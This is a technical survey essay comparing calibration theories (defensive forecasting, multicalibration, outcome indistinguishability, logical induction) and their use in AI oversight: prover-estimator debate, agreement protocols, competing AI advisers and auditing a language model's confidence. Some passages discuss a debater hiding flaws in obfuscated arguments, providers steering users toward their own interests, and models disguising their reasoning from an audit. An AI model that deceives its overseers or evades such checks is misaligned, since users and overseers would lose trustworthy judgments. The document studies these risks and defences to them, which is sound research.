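| Program | Estimator's probabilities | Initial answer | Consistency | Person's verdict | Prover's total |
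|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken, prover says it works | 0%, then 50% for each half | 0 | 0 | 0 on average | 0 |
| Works, prover says so | 100% throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Works, prover says so | 0%, then 50% for each half | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The estimator loses 0.25 by lying. If all the stakes were 1, an honest estimator would lose 1 and a lying one only 0.5, so lying would be the better strategy. The stakes have to grow because a 50% error on each half is enough to hide a 100% error about the whole program.

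### Stability and the main theorem

The factor ρ measures how much errors can grow in this way. Suppose an adversary can randomly corrupt the true answers to the subclaims, provided each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may depend on each other. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the claim it breaks down is then wrong with probability at most ρε. If a program needs both of its halves to work, ρ is 2, and if it needs all ten of its parts to work, ρ is 10.

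Other arguments are more robust. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, an adversary has to reverse a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all studies. If it picks these at random, each favourable study is wrong with probability ¼ and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

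The first of the main theorem's two parts assumes that an honest prover knows the correct answer to every subclaim that may come up and that all its breakdowns are ρ-stable. In a debate with d levels of subclaims, the prover can then expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, however powerful. The proof generalises the last row of the table. An estimator that misstates the probability of the original claim by e immediately saves e/ρ^(d+1), but it loses at least e/ρ^d by the end, either when the person checks a subclaim or when the estimator returns to telling the truth and contradicts itself.

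The second part limits dishonest provers. If a prover answers only a fraction a of the questions correctly, some estimator keeps its average payoff to at most

a/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. This part does not need stability. A prover that hides flaws in unstable arguments therefore gains nothing by it, but an honest prover with only unstable arguments may lose too.

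Together the two parts imply that training should favour honesty. If nearly all questions have stable arguments that the prover can defend, a prover in equilibrium answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, for a chosen ε. In this equilibrium, the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then adapts to it. In practice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to the estimator for each update to the prover.

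The first version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected the definition and joined the paper as authors.

### What the proof takes from outcome indistinguishability

Only the second part of the theorem uses indistinguishability. It requires that the prover be unable to tell the true subclaim answers from answers sampled using the estimator's probabilities. The prover's reward can serve as a test for telling them apart, because a small program can compute it by calling the prover a few times. If no such program can distinguish the two, the prover earns almost the same reward with sampled answers as with true ones. Its expected gain at each level is then at most 2δ, where δ is the largest advantage of any such test.

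Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the condition as nearly equivalent to outcome indistinguishability for outcomes that can take several values. The only difference is that their tests may return any number between −1 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting. The tests receive the estimator's probabilities but cannot run the estimator on other questions. Dwork and colleagues call this level sample access.

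The construction works like the audit-and-correct method, but on the probabilities of all 2^q combinations of answers. A standard bound for online gradient descent, a method that takes a small step against each new error, limits the number of corrections to a multiple of 2^q/δ². The complexity of the earlier algorithm in *Beyond Bernoulli* grows more slowly with the number of possible outcomes, but it also grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. Here that logarithm can be as large as the debaters' neural networks, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a method that doesn't depend on it.

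Nobody can run this construction in practice, because each correction requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to find. It proves that a small estimator exists, but training would have to find it. The word "online" refers only to the gradient method. The proof does not use online calibration, and its questions come from a fixed distribution.

The bound on the estimator's size is proportional to 2^(3q)/η². The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. Since η must be smaller than the honest payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1), the bound also grows as ρ^(2d+2). A full argument has about qᵈ parts, so in deep debates the bound is smaller than the full argument only if ρ is below roughly √q. The drug example would need more than 16 studies per claim to meet this condition, and 2^(3q) would then exceed 10¹⁵. These are upper bounds, and a trained estimator might be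 far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Objections to the debate protocol

When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the first version of the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) to other alignment researchers, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind about obfuscated arguments. A judge can always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw. She saw the problem as recognising the honest arguments among these, and she doubted that the protocol did this for her original examples. She also thought that stability excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step.

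The corrected definition allows such proofs, but this hardly helps. If all q steps must hold, ρ equals q, and producing a useful training signal takes about qᵈ debates. A naive recursive debate in which the honest debater picks subclaims at random does equally well. Barnes's objection therefore still applies to long chains of reasoning.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer that people should distrust arguments that depend on a precise combination of many vague judgements. For mathematics, they suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs and debate only the less formal claims. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving also reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims at the lowest level. But a human judge may not be able to tell whether three pieces of evidence are independent, and it is not yet known which problems have stable arguments.

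Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two systems must have similar abilities, and that the estimator should be able to see the prover's reasoning or context. In the theorem, the estimator can run the prover. Suppose the prover in the example could guess the broken half correctly 60% of the time. Against an estimate of 50%, it would gain 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average. An estimator that can run the prover gets the same guess and changes its estimates for the two halves to 60% and 40%, which removes the gain. Irving accepted that the guarantee fails if the prover is a much stronger model.

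The person judging the end of the debate may also be biased, for example by always finding cheerful claims more probable. Irving called this a big issue. Debate is a shortcut to the result of a much larger process in which people would check every branch of the argument, so a bias that would spoil that process can also spoil the debate. Irving hoped for protocols that tolerate some kinds of systematic error.

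Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no training experiments. Irving said most studies of debate since Barnes's had been too small to detect obfuscated arguments, and wanted more experiments with human participants. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, proposed debates on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof shown to the debaters but not the judge. Such questions would show how often debaters can find stable arguments when they have to rely on a sense of which proof is natural.

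### Agreement without full Bayesian reasoning

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) considers a doctor and a predictive model with different information. The model was trained on more patients than the doctor will ever meet, but the doctor notices how a patient reacts to touch, which the data don't include. For each patient, the model outputs a probability, the doctor responds with her own, and they take turns revising until two successive probabilities are within ε of each other. Then both receive the outcome and move on to the next patient.

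The classical theory of agreement starts from Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two Bayesians with the same prior cannot hold different probabilities for an event if these probabilities are common knowledge between them. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two such Bayesians need only about 1/(ε²δ) messages to agree within ε, with probability 1 − δ. But both have to start from the same correct prior and update it perfectly, which may take far too much computation.

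Collina and colleagues replace perfect updating with conversation calibration. For any given round, the outcome must average v across all conversations in which one party says v in that round and the other has just said v′. This condition uses only the latest two numbers, whereas a perfect Bayesian's forecasts would be calibrated given the entire conversation.

On the odd-even stream, suppose the model is given the date and the person is not. On odd days the model predicts 0.8. If the person kept predicting 0.5, she would violate the condition, because the bit is 1 on 80% of the days with this pair of predictions. She has to predict 0.8 as well, and the conversation ends after two rounds.

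The general proof tracks the squared error, as in multicalibration. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 and the doctor answers 0.7. Since outcomes average 0.7 in such cases, her average squared error is lower than the model's by (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04. As long as at least a fraction δ of conversations continue with a gap of at least ε, each round lowers the average squared error over all cases by at least ε²δ. The squared error starts at 1 or less, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. The final predictions are therefore also more accurate than either party's first ones.

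For ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 1,000 rounds. Real forecasters are only approximately calibrated, and for them the bound is 2,000 rounds after a number of cases of order 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion for these values, ignoring constants. Collina and colleagues keep the number of cases this low by measuring the distance from the forecasts to the nearest perfectly calibrated sequence, which an online algorithm can hold to about √T after T cases. Using ordinary calibration error would require even more cases.

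In another version, both parties only name the treatment they think best, without stating probabilities. They agree when each considers the other's choice at most ε worse than their own. The bound is then 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds, because each disagreement improves the expected result by about ε instead of ε². This bound does not depend on the number of possible outcomes. With n parties, the bound on the number of messages grows only linearly with n, provided that one party is calibrated with respect to each of the others and each of them is calibrated with respect to that party.

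### Objections to the agreement protocol

Collina and colleagues can guarantee that the model meets this condition, but they have to assume that the doctor does. Their efficient algorithm takes any existing model, uses its prediction in the first round and keeps the later ones conversation-calibrated, whoever the other party is. They argue that the assumption about the doctor is much weaker than the usual one, because a Bayesian with a correct prior meets the condition automatically, and their theorem gives Aaronson's result as a special case. Still, a doctor who is too confident in her first impression could fail the condition, and the theorem's guarantee would then not apply.

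Two parties can also agree without combining what they know. Suppose each sees a different fair coin, and the outcome is 1 if the coins match. Both predict 0.5, so they are calibrated and agree at once. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known the outcome. Rafael Frongillo and colleagues gave a condition called information substitutes, which excludes such cases. Roughly, what one party knows must be less useful to someone who already has the other's information. The coins violate this condition because seeing one helps predict the outcome only if you have also seen the other.

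### Competing advisers

An agreement protocol assumes that both parties honestly report what they believe. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption for the AI systems. A user consults several of them, and each provider wants to steer her towards actions that suit it. The paper's main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' interests comes close to her own. For example, each medical model may favour one company's drugs, but these biases cancel out if all the companies take part.

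Calibration plays a role in only one of the paper's three main theorems, and there only through the agreement results. All parties in this theorem are Bayesians with a common prior, so they are calibrated automatically. The user reports her honest estimates and usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best. The argument has three steps:

1. If any one provider switched to honest reporting, the user and that system would soon agree on the value of each action. Under the information substitutes condition, her estimates would then be nearly as good as if she had all the system's information.
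2. It hardly matters which provider switches, because she would learn the same values and act in nearly the same way.
3. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching. Since her interests are close to a weighted average of theirs, she would not gain much either, so she must already be doing almost as well as she would with an honest adviser.

The agreement step makes the bound on the conversation's length very large. Agreement within ζ guarantees only that the user's estimates are within 10ζ^(1/3) of the best possible ones, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires ζ to be one in a million. With two actions and a 10% chance of failure, the bound is then 6 × 10¹³ rounds. The other two theorems don't use calibration. One assumes that an honest adviser could lead the user to exactly the right action, and the other has her choose a single provider after comparing them all.

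Collina and colleagues also tested the assumption about interests. They prompted a language model to imitate a target set of judgements, using 100 different wordings of the prompt. The best weighted average of the 100 versions had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single version for ethical judgements, and about 71% lower for film ratings. Averaging can remove only biases that differ between systems. If all providers wanted to push the user in the same direction, no weighted average of their interests would match the user's.

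## Where the guarantees coincide and where they differ

In prover-estimator debate, the prover earns a stake multiplied by the difference between an outcome and a forecast. The sceptic's gain in the betting game has the same form, and so do the errors in multicalibration, a distinguisher's advantage and a trader's profit. For contexts x, forecasts p and outcomes y, they are all versions of the sum

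Σ w(x, p)(y − p),

where w is the weighting. The theories differ mainly in which weightings they allow, when the outcomes arrive and how small the sum has to be.

### One sum in four theories

Take the forecaster who says 0.5 every day on the odd-even stream, and a weighting of 1 on odd days and −1 on even days. The error y − p averages 0.3 on odd days and −0.3 on even days. The weighting reverses the sign on even days, so the weighted error averages 0.3 over all days. Each theory arrives at this figure in its own way:

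| Theory | Weighting | Meaning of the sum | Result on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive forecasting | Shares the sceptic buys | The sceptic's gain | 0.3 a day |
| Logical induction | Shares the trader buys | The trader's profit | 0.3 a day, once the bits are known |
| Multicalibration | 1 for members of a group with a given score, 0 for everyone else | The group's calibration error | 0.3 too low on odd days, 0.3 too high on even days |
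| Outcome indistinguishability | A(x, 1) − A(x, 0) for a distinguisher A | The distinguisher's advantage | 80% − 50% = 0.3 |

The single-number measure of multicalibration error gave only half of this, 0.15, because each group contains half of the days.

For traders, the formula follows from one step of algebra. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trade as a list of shares plus the cash the trader pays or receives. The cash equals the number of shares times their prices, so each purchase contributes its number of shares times (truth value − price). In one of their examples, a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.90, sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 0.05 and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture at 0.98. The trade is worth 4 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.53 if the conjecture is true, and 4 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.05 + 0.98 = 1.53 if it is false. The sum therefore has one value for each plausible world,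 whereas a sceptic's gain is a single number.

The formula covers so many tests because the outcome y is either 0 or 1. We can therefore write any score f(y) that a test gives a case as f(0) + y(f(1) − f(0)). The outcome affects the score only through the term y(f(1) − f(0)), where f(1) − f(0) is the weight.

A distinguisher that receives several cases at once fits this comparison less well, since how it evaluates one case may depend on the others. Dwork and colleagues also define such distinguishers and consider them closer to online forecasting. If a distinguisher receives m cases, we can replace their real outcomes with simulated ones one at a time. Each replacement gives a test of a single case, so the distinguisher's advantage is at most m times the largest advantage among these single-case tests.

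### Defensive forecasts are outcome indistinguishable

The same algebra lets Perdomo and Recht prove that defensive forecasts are outcome indistinguishable in the online setting. With a list of features Φ(x, p) of length at most M, their general algorithm keeps the average of (y − p)Φ(x, p) to a length of at most M/√T after T days. Now take any test f(x, p, y) whose weight f(x, p, 1) − f(x, p, 0) is a linear combination of the features, with coefficients v. Their lemma implies that

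|average of f on real outcomes − expected average of f on simulated outcomes| ≤ ‖v‖M/√T.

Each day's simulated outcome is 1 with the probability that the forecaster announced that day. The proof splits f as just described. When we subtract the expected simulated score from the real one, f(x, p, 0) cancels and the weight times (y − p) remains. The average of this product is at most ‖v‖ times the length that the algorithm keeps small.

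With the two parity features on the odd-even stream, M is 1. The distinguisher that accepts bits fitting the parity has coefficients 1 and −1, so ‖v‖ is √2. After 10,000 days its advantage is at most 0.014, even against a forecaster that only repeats the previous bit of the same parity.

A test that uses the forecast p does catch this forecaster. A distinguisher that accepts a 1 with probability p and a 0 with probability 1 − p has an advantage of 0.32, the amount a sceptic could earn per share against the forecaster. The distinguisher's weight is 2p − 1, which no combination of parity features can produce. If the judge adds the forecast as a feature for each parity, this weight has coefficients −1, −1, 2 and 2, and the lemma limits the advantage to √20/√T, or about 0.045 after 10,000 days.

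The lemma doesn't require a population of cases, and it holds even if an adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. But it covers only tests that score one day at a time, using the contexts and forecasts that actually occurred. If the simulated outcomes had happened, the forecaster would have made different forecasts afterwards. For example, the forecaster who repeats bits always forecasts the previous real bit of the same parity, but his forecast equals the previous simulated bit of that parity on only 68% of days. A test that uses two days together can therefore distinguish the simulated record from the real one.

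### Seeing prices and seeing sampled truth values

The tests in logical induction have more access to the forecasts than this lemma assumes. A trader's formula may use today's price of the sentence it trades, much as a distinguisher with sample access receives the prediction for the current case. The formula may also use the prices of other sentences, which is closer to oracle access. For example, a trader that profits from a difference between the prices of φ and "not not φ" needs both prices.

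In section 7.3 of their paper, Garrabrant and colleagues mention a variant in which traders sample truth values instead of seeing prices. A sentence with a price of 0.7 would come out true in 70% of draws. The market would have to avoid exploitation by all such traders with probability 1. The paper does not develop the idea, but we can work out the simplest case.

Suppose a trader gets one draw and buys s₁ shares of the sentence if the draw is "true" and s₀ shares if it is "false". At price p, the expected number of shares is

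p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀,

which is a straight line in p. With k draws, it is a polynomial in p of degree at most k. The expected trade therefore varies continuously with the price automatically, whereas ordinary traders are continuous only because the definition restricts their formulas.

A distinguisher with sample access is stronger than a trader with one draw, because it receives the prediction itself and can, for example, accept only when it is exactly 30%. Still, one draw is enough on the odd-even stream. A trader given the date and one draw can have any expected weight of the form a + bp, with different a and b for odd and even days. These are the same weightings that forced the defensive forecaster towards 0.8 and 0.2. With more draws, a trader can also estimate the price, typically to within about 0.005 after 10,000 draws.

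Distinguishers with no access to the predictor also receive outcomes instead of predictions, but they must determine whether an outcome is real or simulated, whereas the trader receives draws known to be simulated and must bet on the real truth value.

### Continuity and a fixed point

In defensive forecasting and logical induction, the size of a bet depends on the forecast, while the forecaster chooses the forecast in response to the bet. Both theories deal with this circularity by making bets continuous. Garrabrant et al. and Vovk et al. both interpret continuity as limited precision, because a trader does not respond to a sufficiently small change in prices.

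The proofs also look for the same kind of safe price. Let Sᵢ(p) be the number of shares that a trader buys of sentence i at the list of prices p. The prices that the adjustment rule of logical induction leaves unchanged satisfy

Σ Sᵢ(p)(yᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ 0 for every choice of zeros and ones yᵢ.

When there is only one sentence, this is the inequality that a defensive forecaster solves each day. Perdomo and Recht point out that the most general form of their condition is a variational inequality, a type of problem that Hartman and Stampacchia studied in 1966. The inequality for several sentences is also a variational inequality.

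This stage of the proof doesn't use the logical relations between sentences. The inequality has to hold for every assignment of truth values, including those in which A and "not A" are both true. The same proof would work for a list of weather events that a forecaster has to predict on the same morning.

In the batch setting, multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability need no fixed point because the outcomes do not react to the predictions. The learner can publish a bad predictor and correct it after an auditor finds an error. In the online setting, the forecaster has to make the correction before the outcome is known. Online multicalibration algorithms also randomise, because the multicalibration tests depend on exact score values and are therefore discontinuous in the forecast.

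### From calibration error to profit and back

A bettor with a limited budget can turn any persistent calibration error into unlimited profit if outcomes arrive promptly. Suppose a weighting w with values between −1 and 1 finds an average error of at least δ > 0 over N days. A sceptic starts with capital 1 and buys εw times his current capital in shares each day. After N days he holds

K = Π (1 + εwₙ(yₙ − pₙ)).

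Vovk and colleagues use the inequality ln(1 + t) ≥ t − t², which holds when t is between −½ and ½. Here it gives ln K ≥ (εδ − ε²)N. If the sceptic chooses ε = δ/2, his capital is at least

e^(δ²N/4).

With δ = 0.3, as on the odd-even stream, he has at least e^22.5, or nearly six billion, after 1,000 days. He can never lose more than his initial 1. If he does not know whether the forecasts are too high or too low, he can split his initial capital between w and −w, which costs him at most half of the final sum.

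A fixed error tolerance therefore cannot guarantee that the forecasts are safe from exploitation. A predictor that is outcome indistinguishable up to 0.05 may leave some distinguisher with an advantage of 0.05. A bettor who uses that distinguisher's weighting, with the right sign, on a long series of new cases can expect to gain 0.05 per share on average. If the error persists, he multiplies his capital by more than 10²⁷ over 100,000 cases. To rule this out, the error has to go to zero as the record grows.

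Late outcomes can prevent a trader from profiting, because it cannot reinvest money tied up in open bets. In the earlier example of ever larger blocks of sentences that are all true or all false, a forecaster who prices every sentence at 0.5 has an average error of at least 0.4 at the end of some blocks. A trader with a budget of 1 can hold at most two open shares at this price, because each could lose 0.5. Since all the sentences in a block have the same truth value, the trader is in effect making one small even-odds bet, however many sentences the block contains. This is why logical induction guarantees a vanishing average error only when the judge waits for feedback.

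Unlimited profit, in turn, does not imply a persistent calibration error. Suppose a fair coin decides each bit, and on day n the forecaster says

0.5 − 0.5/n^(1/4).

These forecasts approach 0.5, so the average error goes to zero under every weighting between −1 and 1 that is fixed before the outcome. But a trader that buys one share a day has an expected profit of about ⅔N^(3/4) after N days. This profit grows from about 667 after 10,000 days to 667,000 after 100 million, while the average error falls from 0.067 to 0.0067. Chance typically moves the profit by only about 50 over the first period and 5,000 over the second, so the trader's losses stay bounded while its profit grows without limit. The forecaster is therefore exploitable even though it is calibrated in the limit. A defensive forecaster tested with a constant feature could not make these forecasts for long, because its total error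 can grow only as √N.

In logical induction, a trader can make money even when there is no calibration error to measure. The earlier trader did so by buying both φ and ψ when the axioms proved only "φ or ψ". Neither sentence is ever proved or disproved, so there is no frequency of outcomes to compare with its price.

### The main differences

The entries below describe the standard version of each theory:

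| | Defensive forecasting | Multicalibration | Outcome indistinguishability | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | A chosen class, continuous in the forecast | A fixed class of groups, at every score | A fixed class of distinguishers | All polynomial-time traders |
| Error | About 1/√T after T days | ε after about 1/ε³ samples | ε after about 1/ε⁴ samples, times the logarithm of the number of distinguishers | Limits only |
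| Outcomes | Arrive before the next forecast | Available for the whole sample | Available for the whole sample | May arrive late or never |
| Subject | Separate events | Separate cases | Separate cases | Logically linked sentences |
| Source of data | An adversary | A fixed distribution | A fixed distribution | Any computable deductive process |
| Beliefs about its own forecasts | None | None | None | Accurate in the limit |

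Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability also have online versions for adversarial data. Logical induction is less general than defensive forecasting in one respect: its deductive process must be computable, so the axioms cannot include the results of an endless sequence of coin tosses. Garrabrant and colleagues note that one could build a market that receives a new random bit each day, but they do not pursue this.

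The lack of error rates in logical induction does not come from the betting argument itself. In the program that computes the prices, trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). The combined trader can gain at most 1, and all the other copies together can lose at most 2. This copy's weighted gain is therefore at most 3, and its own gain can never exceed

3 × 2^(k+b)

in any plausible world. If outcomes arrive promptly, a trader that reinvests its winnings from a persistent error would reach this limit after a number of bets roughly proportional to k + b. The program therefore has to correct the error by then.

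But k is the trader's position in a list of all programs. A 100-bit program may be near number 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and it does not start trading before day k. A defensive forecaster with a list of 20 tests avoids this delay but has no protection against patterns its tests do not detect. When outcomes have no deadline, even the enormous bound on the trader's gain does not limit how long an error lasts, because nobody can compute when a profitable bet will pay out.

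### Defensive forecasting on a larger domain

These comparisons suggest that logical induction might be defensive forecasting with more things to forecast. We can check this by restricting logical induction to sentences that behave like daily weather outcomes. The framework of Garrabrant and colleagues requires only basic true-or-false statements, a way to combine them with "and", "or" and "not", and a process that announces facts about them.

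Suppose the basic statements are "bit 1 is 1", "bit 2 is 1" and so on. Traders may trade the statement about bit n only on day n, and the process reveals the bit before day n + 1. All plausible worlds then agree about past bits, so once a bit is known, a trader's holdings are worth the same in every plausible world. That value equals the sceptic's capital minus its starting amount. The setting is then the 2005 game, played against a mixture of all polynomial-time sceptics, and finding prices reduces to finding a single safe forecast.

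The program that sets the prices did not have to change at all, so this interpretation is right about the mechanism. It also accounts for several of the theorems. When outcomes arrive promptly and the tests are suitable, the forecasts from both methods approach 0.8 and 0.2 on the odd-even stream and 0.5 under Dawid's rule.

However, the restriction removed every bet without an outcome. Including these bets requires a way to value a bet that is still open. The 2005 game has none because each bet pays out before the next begins. Logical induction values open bets using its plausible worlds. This enlarges the domain and also changes what it means to beat the forecaster.

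### Coherence between unsettled sentences

The opposite reading is that the main content of logical induction is coherence between sentences that nobody has settled, and that the other theories have nothing like it. This is too strong for relations that the judge knows in advance. Suppose a defensive forecaster announces a probability a for some event and b for its opposite on the same day. A judge can weight both errors by 1 − a − b. Exactly one of the two outcomes is 1, so the weighted errors add up to

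(1 − a − b)(1 − a − b) = (1 − a − b)².

This is never negative, so the running total stays small only if a + b is close to 1 on nearly all days. In this case, coherence is a calibration test that the judge can run without waiting for the outcomes, because they cancel. The test is equivalent to the trader that buys 1 − a − b shares each of a sentence and its negation. Predictors that output a full probability distribution over several possible outcomes are automatically coherent, as is the estimator in a debate when it gives a probability for every combination of subclaims.

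Logical induction goes further because nobody has to supply the list of relations. Suppose the axioms prove, for each input, that if one program reports an error, another outputs 0. Even if the proofs are extremely long, the price on day n of "the second program outputs 0 on input n" will be at least the price of "the first program reports an error on input n", up to a difference that goes to zero. This follows from affine coherence, the general form of the earlier theorem about linear relations. It applies to every efficiently generated sequence of linear combinations of sentences with bounded coefficients. If every combination in the sequence is worth at least c in every consistent world, the price of the nth combination on day n is at least c in the limit.

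Logical induction's theorems about sentences that the axioms never settle have no close counterpart in the other theories. For example, a logical inductor that starts with only the rules of logic assigns prices to the infinitely many axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with choice, the usual foundation for mathematics. If it treated each axiom as an independent coin toss, the price of "the first n axioms are all true" would go to zero as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, if the axioms are consistent, the limiting prices of these statements all stay above one fixed positive number. The same holds for any consistent list of axioms that a program can write out. No calibration test could require this, because an axiom that is never settled has no outcome y to put into the sum.

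One can also use such a market to estimate what would follow from an unsettled axiom ψ. Dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ gives the price of φ conditional on ψ. The market of these conditional prices is a logical inductor for a deductive process that also outputs ψ. Kosoy's optimal estimators have a similar rule for conditional probabilities, but it applies to questions that are drawn from a distribution and have definite answers.

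Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an algorithm Abram Demski published in 2012 also gives computable probabilities that are coherent in the limit. They instead see the main appeal of their theory in its timing, since its prices become reasonable long before the proofs arrive. A program that assigns every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof has the right limit for every theorem, but its probabilities are no use for judging a theorem it hasn't yet proved.

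The other theories have a counterpart to timing when answers are available. If all past cases of a pattern have turned out true, a defensive forecaster with suitable features will give the next case a probability near 1. A logical inductor can do the same while the number of unanswered cases keeps growing.

A logical inductor also assigns a new probability to the same sentence every day, whereas a defensive forecaster predicts each event once. Only a forecaster that revises its probabilities can expect them to rise or fall, and the self-trust theorems address these expectations for logical inductors. The closest counterpart in calibrated prediction is conversation calibration, which constrains how a doctor and a model revise their predictions but relies on learning each patient's outcome once the conversation ends.

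## What a joint theory could offer alignment

Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical induction would help AI researchers obtain statistical guarantees where these are hard to get, such as for systems that reason about computer programs, their own beliefs and their effects on the world. They expected real systems to rely on approximations, but thought researchers could make those systems more reliable by relating the approximations to an ideal method known to behave well. Their precedent was Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. No computer can carry it out, but its basic idea of consulting many experts and favouring the accurate and simple ones is now common in statistics and machine learning.

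Logical induction already gives some guarantees about programs. Suppose each program in a sequence that can be generated efficiently runs forever, but the axioms cannot prove this. For any time limit that a computer can calculate from n, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to "program n halts within the limit" goes to zero. But nobody can say by which day the probability will be small. Calibrated prediction has error bounds for a specific number of cases, though only for a fixed list of tests. A joint theory would try to keep these error bounds while covering more of what logical induction covers.

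### Error rates for small markets

Garrabrant and colleagues suggested building a market from a few fast traders in a narrow domain, but they did not prove an error bound for it. If outcomes arrive promptly, we can derive one from their construction. Suppose each of N traders can lose at most 1, and a combined trader gives each of them weight 1/N. The prices keep the combined trader's gain to at most 1, so the N traders' gains add up to at most N. Any one trader can gain at most 2N − 1, because the other N − 1 traders can lose at most N − 1 in total.

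Take ten weightings with values between −1 and 1, and let one trader bet on each weighting and another against it. That makes 20 traders, none of which can gain more than 39. A trader that starts with 1 and reinvests its winnings can therefore never hold more than 40. As calculated earlier, an average error of δ over T outcomes would let it reach e^(δ²T/4) if it chose its stakes well. So the average error under each weighting is at most

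2√(ln 40 / T),

or about 0.04 after 10,000 outcomes, provided the designer fixes T in advance and sets the traders' stakes to suit it. With 1,000 weightings instead of ten, the bound rises only to 0.06. The basic bound for defensive forecasting would be 0.32 if all 1,000 features were active at once.

The market also limits incoherence, even if nobody ever settles any of the sentences. Suppose one of the 20 traders buys 1 − a − b shares each of a sentence priced at a and its negation priced at b. It gains (1 − a − b)² each day in every plausible world. Its total gain cannot exceed 39, so the sum of the two prices can differ from 1 by 0.1 or more on at most 3,900 days. This bound is weak, but the original theory has no finite bound of this kind that a user could calculate in practice.

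These bounds do not contradict the theorem that no logical inductor has a computable general convergence rate, because a market with 20 traders is not a logical inductor. It protects only against the patterns its traders look for. Designers can partly address this by adding traders. Each trader can be very simple, contributing one piece of knowledge, and the bound grows so slowly with the number of traders that a market can include thousands. But the designers still have to think of the patterns, and an adversary who knows which patterns the traders cover can look for errors elsewhere.

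The arithmetic also assumes that we can find the market's prices. A short binary search does this for a single event, but it is only a conjecture that gradient descent would quickly find good enough prices for many linked sentences.

### Auditing a model on subgroups of questions

A trained language model does not choose its probabilities by searching for safe prices, so none of these guarantees apply to it. Its developers can instead compare its confidence with how often it is right, and adjust the confidence where the two differ. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) did this for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by predicting whether each of its answers to four sets of test questions was correct.

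Earlier work had corrected such confidence scores separately for each topic. Fedorova and colleagues found that errors within a topic can cancel out. Among held-out answers about computer security with scores of 70–80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so the scores looked well calibrated. They then split these answers by whether the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning:

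| Computer-security answers | Average score | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning considers several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| All others | 76.4% | 90.6% |

These figures imply that about two fifths of the answers belong to the first group. A user who relied on the topic score would trust the answers in that group far too much.

To find such groups, another language model answered questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step. A multicalibration algorithm then corrected the scores for topics and reasoning groups together. Compared with correcting for topics alone, this lowered the average squared error on held-out questions by 4.5% to 15.0%, depending on the test set, and left calibration within topics about the same. Correcting for reasoning groups alone also calibrated the scores within topics much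 better than ordinary calibration did, although the algorithm was not given the topics.

The audit could fail if the written reasoning does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Fedorova and colleagues reply that they only need some statistical link between the reasoning and the errors. They also never use the corrected scores to train the model, so the procedure gives it no incentive to disguise its reasoning. Their reply would fail if developers rewarded models for good scores.

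Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can lower the squared error only if they carry information about the errors that the existing groups do not. Written reasoning may keep providing such information as models become more capable, but this remains a conjecture. The guarantee also assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the old ones, and a new product or a new kind of user could change that distribution.

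### Rare disasters

Fedorova and colleagues use a definition that allows larger errors in smaller groups. The average squared calibration error in a group can be as large as α divided by the group's share of all cases. With α = 0.001, this allows a typical error of about 0.1 in a group that makes up 10% of cases, about 0.32 in a group that makes up 1%, and any error at all in a group that makes up 0.1%.

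Online forecasts have the same problem. With M = 1, the general bound of Perdomo and Recht limits the average weighted error to 0.01 after 10,000 forecasts. If a test picks out one kind of case, the errors on those cases can add up to 100. Their average is then at most 0.1 if there are 1,000 such cases and 0.5 if there are 200. With 100 or fewer, the bound is at least 1, which any forecasts would satisfy. A system could put the chance of a disaster at 0% on 50 occasions, be wrong every time and add only 0.005 to the average error.

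A designer who knows which cases matter can run the forecasting algorithm separately on them. The error bound then depends on how many such cases there are, so the average error on 100 dangerous cases is at most 0.1 instead of 1. This helps with accidents that someone has anticipated and that happen fairly often, such as a coding assistant deleting the wrong file.

A joint theory would not help with a disaster that must never happen, because the forecaster corrects itself only after errors. An auditor also cannot confirm a very small probability from the record of forecasts and outcomes, which is why the Alignment Research Center wants to estimate such risks without sampling.

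### Claims that overseers check late or never

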